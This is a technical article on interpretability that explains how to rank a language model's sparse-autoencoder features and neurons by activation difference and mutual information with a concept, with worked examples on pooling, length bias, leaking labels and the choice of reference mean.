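# Ranking a Model's Features by Their Association with a Concept: Activation Difference, Mutual Information and Their Pitfalls

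## What is being ranked and why

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Researchers call this list the model's internal state. It contains much information about the text, but a single number in it may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

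Researchers therefore look for better units to read, and their tools supply many of them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), for example, worked with about 16,000 units per layer in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Someone studying how a model handles Turkey, French, or a particular diagnosis wants perhaps a dozen of these, and usually finds them by ranking. The researcher collects texts, labels each one as inside or outside the group, scores every unit by how closely its output follows the label, and reads the top of the list. A common score combines activation difference and mutual information. Activation difference is how far a unit's average output in the group lies from some reference average. Mutual information is how much knowing the unit's output reduces uncertainty about the label.

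These units are called "features", a word that causes some confusion because older papers often use it for a quality of the text. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for a number that a network computes and "concept" for a quality that a text may or may not have. The distinction matters here because a ranking is meant to show which features go with which concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

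Most rankings today start from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a language model's internal states. Researchers turned to SAEs because the model's own individual units, its neurons, proved hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of one neuron that may respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with an overlapping combination of neurons. Researchers use SAEs to try to separate these combinations.

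It works in two steps. An encoder turns the internal state *x* into a longer list of feature activations *h*, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation *x̂* of the state from that list:

*h* = ReLU(*x*·*W*enc + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *h*·*W*dec + *b*dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*h*‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the activations. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes most activations to zero.

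To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the internal state has only two numbers, *x* = (3, 4), and the SAE has three features and no decoder bias.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Bias | Weighted sum plus bias | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only feature 3 fires. The decoder multiplies its activation by its direction and gets 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), close to the original (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.25. An activation of 5 would have rebuilt the state exactly. This gap is typical of basic SAEs because the penalty pushes activations down, so they tend to be too small. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the *K* largest activations (TopK) or zeroing any activation below a threshold learned for each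 feature (JumpReLU). In all these designs, most features output zero on most tokens, so most of the values in a feature's average over a set of texts are zeros.

Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and a decoder direction, which is what it contributes to the rebuilt state. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as the detecting part and the decoder as the generating part. A ranking by activation difference or mutual information uses only the encoder's output.

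The same scores apply to single neurons. A neuron in one of the model's feed-forward blocks also adds its activation times a fixed vector to the internal state (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026), so it has its own counterpart of a decoder direction. Interest in reading neurons directly revived in late 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026, from Anthropic's fellows program) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Neurons can output negative numbers and SAE features normally cannot, so it helps to score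 each pole separately when ranking neurons.

### The table of texts and features

Every score discussed here is computed from the same table. Each row is a text, each column is a feature, and one extra column holds the label. The entries below are invented.

| Text | Label | "Turkey" feature | "Ankara" feature | "Any country" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry crossed the Bosphorus at dawn | Turkey | 4.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
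| Ankara raised interest rates again | Turkey | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Peru opened a new coastal railway | other | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Boil the pasta for nine minutes | other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature outputs one number per token, so to fill a cell, the researcher must pool the numbers for a whole text into one, for instance by taking the largest. When there are many groups, such as fifty countries, the researcher usually makes a one-versus-rest comparison, which compares one group at a time with all the others merged into a single class.

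The simplest summary of a column ignores how strongly the feature fires and asks only whether it fires at all. That leaves four kinds of text, which a two-by-two count records. Take 1,000 texts, 100 of them about Turkey, and suppose that the "Turkey" feature produces these counts:

| | About Turkey | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 20 |
| Feature silent | 40 | 880 |

Three quantities follow directly:

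- **Firing rate** is the share of all texts on which the feature fires: 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.
- **Precision** is the share of the feature's firings that fall on the concept: 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of concept texts on which the feature fires: 60 out of 100, or 60%.

Precision and recall usually pull against each other, which is easiest to see with all three features side by side.

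| Feature | Fires on Turkey texts | Fires on other texts | Firing rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Turkey" | 60 | 20 | 8% | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| "Ankara" | 10 | 0 | 1% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| "Any country" | 95 | 405 | 50% | 19% | 95% | 0.32 |

F1, in the last column, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains how to interpret units that score high on only one of them. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French. With low precision and high recall, the unit may represent something broader than the label or respond to several unrelated things, and the count alone cannot show which.

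Precision also depends on the mix of texts. A feature unrelated to Turkey would have a precision of about 10% here, because 10% of the texts are about Turkey. If half the texts were about Turkey, the same "Turkey" feature's precision would rise from 75% to about 96%, while its recall would stay at 60%. Jørgensen and Hansen ran into this problem when they matched features to thousands of posts with user-assigned tags, some common and some rare. They used a calibrated F1, which reweights the false alarms as if every tag had the same frequency, so that scores for different tags are comparable.

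### Where the scores came from

Ranking by averages is older than the use of SAEs on language models. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) introduced a method called Probeless. The usual approach at the time was to train a classifier, or "probe", to predict a grammatical property such as number or tense from the model's internal state, and then rank neurons using it. Probeless instead computes each neuron's mean activation for every value of the property, adds up the absolute differences between those means over all pairs of values, and ranks the neurons by the total. With two values, the total is the absolute difference in means.

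They tested it on multilingual BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer, across nine languages. The rankings were somewhat consistent. In one middle layer, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, where chance would give about 13.

Two years later, Gurnee and colleagues listed several established ways to score neurons against a yes-or-no label, including the absolute difference between class means, the mutual information between neuron and label, and the size of a neuron's coefficient in a classifier trained to use few inputs. They added two methods of their own, and first narrowed the candidates using the mean difference, which takes little compute. Their study covered more than 100 such labels in seven models.

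Later work applied the same scores to SAE features with little change. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four selection rules from recent work: the difference in mean activation, the difference in firing frequency, the overlap between the features those two select, and mutual information. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses the plain mean difference, while *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) computes mutual information from whether a feature fires, ignoring how strongly. A score that combines activation difference with mutual information therefore uses two measures that are already in use separately.

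### Three purposes for a ranking

People use these rankings to describe what a model represents, to detect a concept in new text, and to choose features for steering, which means changing the model's output by adding a feature's decoder direction to the internal state. People often use the same scores for all three purposes, even though what makes a feature good depends on the purpose.

**Description** is the least demanding purpose. The researcher knows the label and wants to learn which concepts go with it. Peng and colleagues give the example of asking which concepts predict partisanship in speeches to the US Congress, where the party is known. Narrow features are useful here. The "Ankara" feature fires on only one Turkey text in ten, but the researcher learns something specific from it, and a list of twenty such features may be more informative than one broad feature. Narrow features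 are also common, because SAEs often spread one concept over several of them, which researchers call feature splitting.

**Detection** is stricter, because a detector that misses nine texts in ten is of little use. It needs both precision and recall on texts that were not used in the ranking, so the "Turkey" feature is the best of the three. But a single feature may not be the best tool. Peng and colleagues review a study of 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features failed to beat classifiers built on the model's original internal state. They suggest this is because the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original. For someone who has labelled texts and wants only a detector, an ordinary classifier is the sensible first choice.

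**Steering** depends on how the output changes when someone changes the feature, which the table of texts and features does not record. Benchmarks such as *AxBench* (2025), a test suite built around lists of concepts, now score steering and detection separately.

Arad and colleagues show that a feature can fire on certain tokens without making the model much more likely to produce them, and vice versa. For each feature, they first found the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score measures how often the feature fires most strongly on those tokens, and the output score measures how much boosting the feature raises their probability in the model's output. One feature from layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. When they boosted it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as though the preceding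 word were "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

In the two models studied, features with high input scores were typically in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were in roughly the last third. Few features scored high on both. This is a problem for a ranking based on whole texts. The "hair" feature probably fires just before the word "hair" appears, so it would tend to fire in the same texts as a feature that responds to the word itself. After pooling, the two features' columns could look much alike, even though only one of the features steers well.

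A version of this problem had already come up in work on grammatical properties. Antverg and Belinkov distinguished information that a model encodes from information that it uses, and found that the two overlap but are not the same. The Probeless ranking did not do especially well when they measured how accurately a classifier could predict the property from its top neurons, but it was better than the two classifier-based rankings at picking neurons that changed the model's predictions when altered.

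Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a reason to expect the mismatch in general. A ranking is computed from the internal states that ordinary text produces, but an intervention can push the state in a direction in which those states never varied. The recorded data then don't constrain how the model will respond, and collecting more texts of the same kind would not necessarily help. Their proof covers differences in class means, correlations and any other score computed only from observed activations and outputs.

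One of their examples, picked after the main analysis as an illustration, is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed that probability, although it altered the model's internal state four times as much as removing the 23rd-ranked feature did. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, so on this prompt the feature had been making the correct answer less likely.

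Some recent pipelines deal with this by adding a second stage. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by the difference in firing rate between task prompts and neutral prompts and keeps the top 300. It then sets each one to a fixed strength on separate prompts and discards those that hardly change the model's output.

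## Preparing the texts, labels and activations

A ranking reflects every difference between the group's texts and the comparison texts, including those unrelated to the concept. If the Turkey texts are longer than the others, or all contain the word "Turkey", features that track length or the word can rank highly. The scores cannot correct for this, because such differences look just like the concept in the table of texts and features. The researcher has to deal with them while preparing the data.

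### Choosing what to compare

The result of a one-versus-rest comparison depends on which texts make up the rest. The "any country" feature from the earlier example fires on 95% of Turkey texts. It looks like an excellent Turkey feature when the rest consists of recipes and match reports, where it rarely fires, but it shows almost no difference when the rest consists of texts about Peru, Japan and Greece, where it fires about as often. Both comparisons are legitimate, but you need the second to find what sets Turkey apart from other countries.

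A researcher can also keep all the groups separate and look for features that help tell any of them apart. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 22 countries in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. A feature can do well in such a comparison without being specific to one country. In their toy example, a tea feature carries information about the label because it fires on texts about Japan and the United Kingdom but never on texts about the United States. Overlapping labels cause problems in either design. The 22 countries include England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate labels, so in a one-versus-rest ranking for Scotland, each time a feature for British institutions fired on a United Kingdom text, it would count as a false alarm.

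Matched pairs, in which two texts are the same except for the concept, offer the tightest control. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) used them to look for features linked to the Big Five personality traits. A language model wrote 500 pairs per trait. Both texts in a pair open with the same situation, such as a friend needing reassurance after a break-up. One then describes how a person high in the trait would react, and the other describes how a person low in the trait would react. Because the model under study reads from left to right, its activations are identical over the shared opening, and any difference must come from the reaction.

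The reactions still use different words, and a feature might respond to those words rather than to the trait. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model reword all the pairs, then recounted how many texts of each kind activated the feature they had selected for each trait.

| Trait | Original, high / low | Difference | Reworded, high / low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 |
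| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 |

All five differences stayed above the study's minimum of 80, but the neuroticism feature lost 45% of its difference and the openness feature lost 28%, which suggests that part of each original difference came from particular wordings. The test also can't rule out features that respond to a kind of word rather than to the trait, because a reworded text still uses words of the same kind. In the published example, "warm, empathetic support" became "gentle, understanding encouragement", so a feature for kind words in general would pass. The agreeable reaction in that example also begins with "so" and the disagreeable one with "but", both before and after rewording. If many pairs follow that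 pattern, a feature for "but" could be mistaken for a feature for low agreeableness.

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared inputs that differed only in the answer to a question. The text left the question open, for instance whether a grandson or his grandfather was uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab. They added either the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") or the other one ("grandson"), and read the features only at the answer.

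Of the 139 selected features with an available description, 123 matched the social category they were selected for. Many of these features concern the answer words themselves. Among the 38 features for gender identity, 34 relate to pronouns, nouns such as "women", or family roles. This is expected from the design, because "grandfather" differs from "grandson" in age as well as in fitting the stereotype. A set of pairs can separate age from stereotype only if it also contains questions for which "grandson" is the stereotyped answer.

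### Pooling the tokens of a text

Write *z*(*t*) for a feature's activation on token *t* of a text with *T* tokens. The three common ways to turn these into one number are:

- Maximum pooling: *a* = max over *t* of *z*(*t*)
- Mean pooling: *a* = (1/*T*) · Σ *z*(*t*)
- Last-token pooling: *a* = *z*(*T*)

If a feature's activations on a ten-token text are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, then the maximum is 6, the mean is 0.8 and the last-token value is 2.

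Maximum pooling keeps a feature's strongest activation wherever it occurs, which suits concepts that a text mentions only once. It discards how often the feature fired, and a single outlier can decide the result. Mean pooling takes every token into account but dilutes brief responses. A single activation of 6 gives a mean of 0.3 in a 20-token text and 0.03 in a 200-token text. Last-token pooling keeps only the activation at the final token, where the model can have gathered information from the whole text. It misses a feature that fired only on "Bosphorus" in the third word.

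The amount of information in the last token also depends on which token it is. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites earlier findings that models store a summary of a sentence at its full stop. The personality study contains a likely example. About 86% of the conscientiousness feature's strongest activations fell on full stops, yet the feature fired on 347 of the conscientious texts and only 31 of the others. Since sentences of both kinds end in a full stop, the feature must reflect something about the preceding text. If one group consists of sentences and the other of headlines without full stops, last-token pooling compares two different kinds of position.

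None of the three methods is consistently best in tests. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored texts on environmental, social and governance themes using directions in the model's internal state. Last-token pooling worked best for the environmental theme and maximum pooling for the other two. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training data, found that last-token pooling did slightly better than mean pooling (2.24% against 1.96% on one benchmark). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones that use the model's internal state at the last token. The SAE classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets when they also used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used the maximum over all tokens. Much of that gain disappeared when the ordinary classifiers could also use all the tokens.

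The choice of pooling also affects which kind of feature ranks highest. Der and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the features most active in a text and asked it to pick that text out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with maximum pooling and 87.0% when they summed each feature's activations over the tokens. They attribute the difference to rare, word-specific features, which maximum pooling ranks higher, so a ranking built on maximum pooling is likely to contain many of them. Such features identify a text well but describe it less completely. When a judge saw a summary of the text, it preferred features from an SAE trained on averaged internal states 79.7% of the time.

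Mean pooling does not remove the influence of particular words. Der and colleagues describe averaging as a filter that smooths away detail specific to single tokens, whereas *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that it preserves surface details along with meaning. When ranking features, it is safer to assume that surface details remain. If every Turkey text contains the word "Turkey" and no other text does, averaging weakens the word's feature, but the feature still separates the groups.

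With mean pooling, the SAE should process each token before any averaging. Suppose a feature's weighted sums on two tokens are 4 and −4. ReLU turns these into 4 and 0, with a mean of 2. Averaging first gives 0, and the feature appears inactive. For an SAE trained on single tokens, Der and colleagues measured a normalised reconstruction error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averaged states.

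The pooling method should stay the same throughout. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and then scored new texts by the maximum over all tokens. The results were worse in every case, which shows that a direction fitted at one position may not work at others, though it doesn't show which pooling method is better. A ranking made with maximum pooling should also be tested with maximum pooling.

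### Text length

Under maximum pooling, a long text gives a feature more chances to fire. If a feature fires on a share *p* of tokens, independently of one another, the probability that it fires at least once in a text of *T* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | 20-token texts | 64-token texts | 200-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 47% | 87% |
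| 10% | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Suppose that the 100 Turkey texts are encyclopedia paragraphs of 200 tokens and the 900 others are single sentences of 20 tokens. A semicolon feature that fires on 1% of tokens in both groups would fire in about 87 of the Turkey texts and 164 of the others. Its F1 for Turkey would be 0.50, well above the 0.32 of the "any country" feature, although semicolons have nothing to do with Turkey. Real features tend to fire several times in the same text, so the effect is smaller than the formula predicts, but they are still more likely to fire in longer texts. A text's maximum activation also tends to rise with length, because the largest of 200 values tends to exceed the largest of 20.

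Mean pooling removes this length bias from a feature's average activation, because a feature that behaves the same way on every token has the same expected mean in texts of any length. The bias remains in scores that only record whether the feature fired. A text's mean activation is above zero exactly when its maximum is, so those scores are identical under mean and max pooling.

The simplest remedy is to make the texts equally long. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, cut all their texts to 64 tokens. They also say that maximum pooling reduces sensitivity to length. It does, compared with adding up activations, but the table shows that much of the sensitivity remains, so their comparison still depends on cutting the texts. Cutting can remove the concept if it appears late in a text. The alternative is to choose texts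 so that both groups have similar lengths.

Reading features at positions that occur once per text also avoids the problem. *Many Are My Names* (2026) does this for conversations, using the tokens at the boundaries between parts. It also reads features at the words "you" and "I" and takes the highest activation over all their occurrences, which brings the length effect back if one group uses those words more often.

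### Tokens to leave out

Some tokens produce large activations whatever the text is about. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested words from across the vocabulary and found that more than 98% produced extreme values in the model's internal state at the start of the input, but rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and line breaks can also produce extreme values.

SAE features can have the same problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a group of features whose highest activation occurs only on the marker that opens every input. The study's coffee feature also fires on this marker, about as strongly as on text about coffee. Under maximum pooling, every text would then appear to mention coffee. The feature's column in the table would be nearly constant, so a ranking for "coffee" could miss it.

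Researchers should therefore keep the opening marker in the input but exclude it from the pooling. Deleting it from the input would only move the first real word into the position that causes the extreme values. Markers that separate the turns of a conversation should also stay in the input but out of the pooling, unless the researcher wants to study those positions.

### Labels that leak

A label leaks when a simple cue in the text reveals it. Country labels leak easily because texts about a country usually name it. Khanuja and colleagues examined how this affects the features a ranking selects.

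Khanuja and colleagues took statements from CANDLE, a collection about the cultures of more than 240 countries and regions. They kept the 22 countries with at least 500 statements and sampled 100 statements for each. CANDLE was built by searching for sentences that mention a country, so every statement contains the country's name or a variant such as "American". Many also describe well-known facts, such as the maple leaf on the Canadian flag. Khanuja and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write another 100 statements per country about lesser-known customs, with instructions to avoid the country's name, its nationality adjectives, its cities and its famous landmarks. Another model checked the statements for accuracy, and the final set contained 4,334.

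They recorded each feature's maximum activation over each statement and selected features by their mutual information with the country label. For Gemma-2-2B, they did this once with the CANDLE statements alone and once with the full, augmented set, and compared which of the model's 26 layers the selected features came from.

| Layer | CANDLE alone | Augmented set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.11% | 0.17% |
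| 1 to 5 together | 22.13% | 5.53% |
| 16 to 24, each | 1.7–2.9% | 5.0–7.1% |

If the features were spread evenly, each layer would contain 3.8% of them. Layer 0 supplied almost four times that share with CANDLE alone, but almost none with the augmented set.

In layer 0, the first layer, the model has done little to combine a token with its surroundings, so features there mostly reflect the token itself. A layer-0 feature for the word "Turkish" would separate the CANDLE statements about Turkey from the rest very well, and you could not tell from its score alone that it detects a word. In the augmented set, about half the Turkey statements never name the country. The word feature does not fire on those, but a feature for something described in both halves, such as a style of cooking, can. Such features tend to come from later layers, and they move up the ranking when the augmented set is used.

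The leak affected lower-ranked features most. Selection using CANDLE alone yielded 4,473 features, and only 888 of them, about one in five, were also selected using the augmented set. The features with the highest mutual information were largely the same in both selections. A researcher who inspects only the first few could therefore miss how much the rest of the list depends on the wording of the data.

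The comparison cannot show that country names caused the whole change. The augmented set still includes the original 100 statements per country, with their country names, and it differs from CANDLE in size, writing style and the rarity of its facts. Ranking the same statements with and without the names would isolate the effect of the names. Khanuja and colleagues wrote instructions for removing them, which turn "a popular product in Canada" into "a popular product", but they used the rewritten statements for a separate test. In that test, a simple classifier using the internal state of the larger Gemma-2-9B could still identify the country, with an average F1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. The model's internal state therefore contains information about a country beyond its name.

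Removing names from the texts makes the ranking rely less on names, but it also makes the labels noisier. A statement such as "tea is popular" fits many countries once the name is gone, so its label becomes partly arbitrary. Whether to remove names depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to detect any mention of Turkey has reason to keep a feature for the word, but someone studying what a model knows about Turkish customs does not.

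Labels can also leak through words that don't name the concept. Ma and colleagues studied features that earlier work had associated with reasoning. They compared worked solutions with ordinary web text and, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, took the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in mean activation. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting weak effects. In the 14 combinations in the main results, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect.

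The test is strict because it classifies each feature by the strongest result among several ways of inserting the words, and a feature that tracks reasoning might still respond to "therefore". Even so, the results show that a large difference in activation between worked solutions and web text is weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also give a reason why SAEs might favour such words. Suppose that the internal state for a piece of reasoning has two parts: a fixed cue of size *a*, such as the word "wait", and a varied part of size *b*, spread over *n* directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. The sparsity penalty λ removes small values. In the simplified model they analyse, the share of the varied part's energy (its squared size) that survives is at most

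√(2/π) · exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*n* / (2*b*)

With *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, the limit is 48% for 25 directions and 5% for 100. A cue of the same size occupies a single direction and keeps 64% of its energy, no matter how many directions the rest is spread over. The model leaves out much of how SAEs learn, and Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments. It suggests that when a word and a more complex behaviour occur together, an SAE is more likely to have a clear feature for the word.

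Cues can also come from a task's format. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examined features that a classifier had used to predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Of 711 features, 679 exceeded the study's limit for artifact risk in every setting where the classifier had selected them. A quick precaution is to train a classifier on word counts alone before computing any feature scores. If it predicts the label almost perfectly, features for those words can too.

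### What to record

Two researchers who use the same model and the same score can still get different rankings if they prepare the texts, labels or activations differently. To repeat a ranking, someone else needs to know the following.

| Choice | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model and features | Exact model version, layers, and which SAE or neurons |
| Texts | Source, number per group, and which texts a language model wrote or reworded, with the instructions it received |
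| Labels | Who or what assigned them, and which labels overlap |
| Comparison | One-versus-rest, many groups or matched pairs, and what the comparison texts contain |
| Length | Distribution of token counts in each group, and any cutting or matching |
| Pooling | Maximum, mean or last token, and whether averaging came before or after the SAE |
| Excluded tokens | Opening marker, turn markers, punctuation, or none |
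| Known cues | Names or other words removed, and how well word counts alone predict the label |

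## Measuring the activation difference from a reference mean

Once pooling has given each text one number per feature, measuring the activation difference takes only two averages and a subtraction. Write *m*(*g*) for a feature's mean activation over the texts in group *g*, counting the texts on which it is silent as zeros. The difference is

Δ(*g*) = *m*(*g*) − reference mean

If a feature averages 2.4 on Turkey texts and its reference mean is 0.3, its difference is 2.1. The researcher has to choose which reference to subtract and whether to rescale the result, and either choice can change which features rank highest.

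### Choosing the reference

With *K* groups, the usual references are:

- the mean over all groups, (1/*K*) · Σ *m*(*c*), in which every group counts equally
- the mean over the other groups, which leaves out *g* and divides by *K* − 1
- the pooled mean, which is the average over all texts regardless of group

Khanuja and colleagues used the mean over all countries to see which country a model's answers most resembled, and the mean over the other countries to build steering directions. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise uses the mean over the other languages, and ranks each language's features from highest to lowest difference.

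The mean over all groups and the mean over the other groups always put a group's features in the same order. Call the mean over the other groups *B*. The mean over all groups is then [*m*(*g*) + (*K* − 1)*B*]/*K*, and subtracting it from *m*(*g*) gives

*m*(*g*) − [*m*(*g*) + (*K* − 1)*B*]/*K* = ((*K* − 1)/*K*) · (*m*(*g*) − *B*)

Including the target country in the reference mean shrinks every feature's difference by the same factor, so the order stays the same. In a toy example from Khanuja and colleagues, a rice feature averages 4.67 on statements about Japan and zero on those about the United States and the United Kingdom. Its difference for Japan is 4.67 when measured from the mean of the other two countries and 3.11, two-thirds as much, when measured from the mean of all three. With 22 countries the factor is about 0.95. The choice of reference mean matters only for a fixed cut-off,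 such as keeping every difference above 1.

When groups differ in size, larger groups count for more in the pooled mean. Suppose a collection has 100 texts about Turkey, 100 about Greece and 800 about the United States. One feature responds to olives, and another responds to the word "turkey", including when it means the bird that Americans eat at Thanksgiving.

| Feature | Mean, Turkey | Mean, Greece | Mean, US | Turkey's difference from other groups | From all groups | From pooled mean |
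|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olives | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Word "turkey" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.1 |

The word feature ranks higher when the reference mean weights each country equally, but the olive feature ranks higher with the pooled mean, because most of the texts are American and the olive feature doesn't activate on them.

The pooled mean also makes differences harder to compare between groups. If a group makes up a share *w* of the texts, its difference from the pooled mean is (1 − *w*) times its difference from the average of all the other texts. In the same collection, a feature that averages 3 on Greece and zero elsewhere would have a difference of 2.7, while the same pattern for the United States would give 0.6. Averaging the group means avoids this, but it gives a group of ten texts, whose mean is unreliable, as much weight as a group of a thousand. If all groups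 are the same size, as they nearly were for Khanuja and colleagues, the pooled mean equals the average of the group means.

None of these references separates a group well from a few close neighbours. Khanuja and colleagues found a feature for olives and olive oil that was prominent for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. If its mean activation were the same in those four countries and zero in the other 18, the average over the 21 countries other than Turkey would be a seventh of Turkey's mean. The feature's difference for Turkey would then be only a seventh smaller than that of an equally strong feature that fired for Turkey alone.

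A single group can also serve as the reference. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) compared features across translations of the same 500 sentences, using either the average of the other languages or English alone as the reference. They ranked features by the absolute size of the difference, so with English as the reference, the same English feature could appear in every other language's list. Suppose a feature for English averages 10 on English and zero on nine other languages. For each of the nine, the difference is −10 when English is the reference, but only −1.1 when the reference is the average of all the other languages, including English.

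### Firing rate and size

A feature's mean is the product of its firing rate *p* and its average activation when it fires, *s*:

*m* = *p* · *s*

Texts that don't activate a feature add nothing to its total activation but still count in the number of texts. Features that behave very differently can therefore have the same activation difference, as these invented examples show.

| Feature | Group: rate × size | Other texts: rate × size | Difference |
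|---|---|---|---|
| Fires more often | 80% × 2.5 = 2.0 | 40% × 2.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fires more strongly | 50% × 4 = 2.0 | 50% × 2 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fires rarely but very strongly | 2% × 50 = 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

If the group has 100 texts, the rarely firing feature's whole difference comes from two of them, and removing one would cut that difference by about half. The feature that fires more strongly would look useless if we recorded only whether it fired.

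When a feature fires on both sides, you can split its difference exactly. With *g* for the group and *r* for the reference texts,

Δ = (*p*(*g*) − *p*(*r*)) · (*s*(*g*) + *s*(*r*))/2 + (*s*(*g*) − *s*(*r*)) · (*p*(*g*) + *p*(*r*))/2

The term before the plus sign reflects how often the feature fires, and the term after it reflects how strongly. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of group texts, with an average activation of 5 when it fires, and on 20% of the others, with an average of 3. Its difference is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4, of which 1.6 comes from firing more often and 0.8 from firing more strongly.

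Some studies ignore activation size and compare only how often features fire. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looks for features of informal language and ranks them by their firing rate on slang minus their firing rate on literal language. The top English feature in one layer fired on 59.9% of the slang examples and 7.8% of the literal ones. Features with similar differences can still vary widely in precision. The seventh-ranked feature fired on 40.4% of the slang and 23.1% of the literal examples, a difference of 17.3 percentage points. The ninth-ranked feature fired on 17.3% and 0.3%, a difference of 17.0 points. With equal numbers of slang and literal examples, the seventh-ranked feature would have a precision of about 64% and the ninth-ranked one about 98%. Firing rates and activation sizes are therefore worth listing beside each difference.

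### Why large activations dominate

A raw difference is on the same scale as the feature's activations, and that scale varies from feature to feature. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports that firing counts and total activations vary widely across features. If one feature's activations are ten times as large as another's, its difference will be ten times as large even when both fire on the same texts.

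Part of this variation is arbitrary, because doubling the length of a feature's decoder direction and halving its activation leaves the rebuilt state unchanged. In the earlier worked example, feature 3 contributed 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the rebuilt state. An activation of 2.25 with a direction of (1.2, 1.6) would contribute the same. Guo and colleagues remove this ambiguity by multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction, which measures how much the feature adds to the model's internal state.

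Ranking across layers adds another problem, because internal states tend to grow with depth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that in "pre-normalisation" language models, a common type, the state at any point is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If those outputs are unrelated and all have size *c*, the sum of *n* of them has a size of about *c*√*n*. With two components per layer, the state after 25 layers would be about 3.5 times as large as the state after two.

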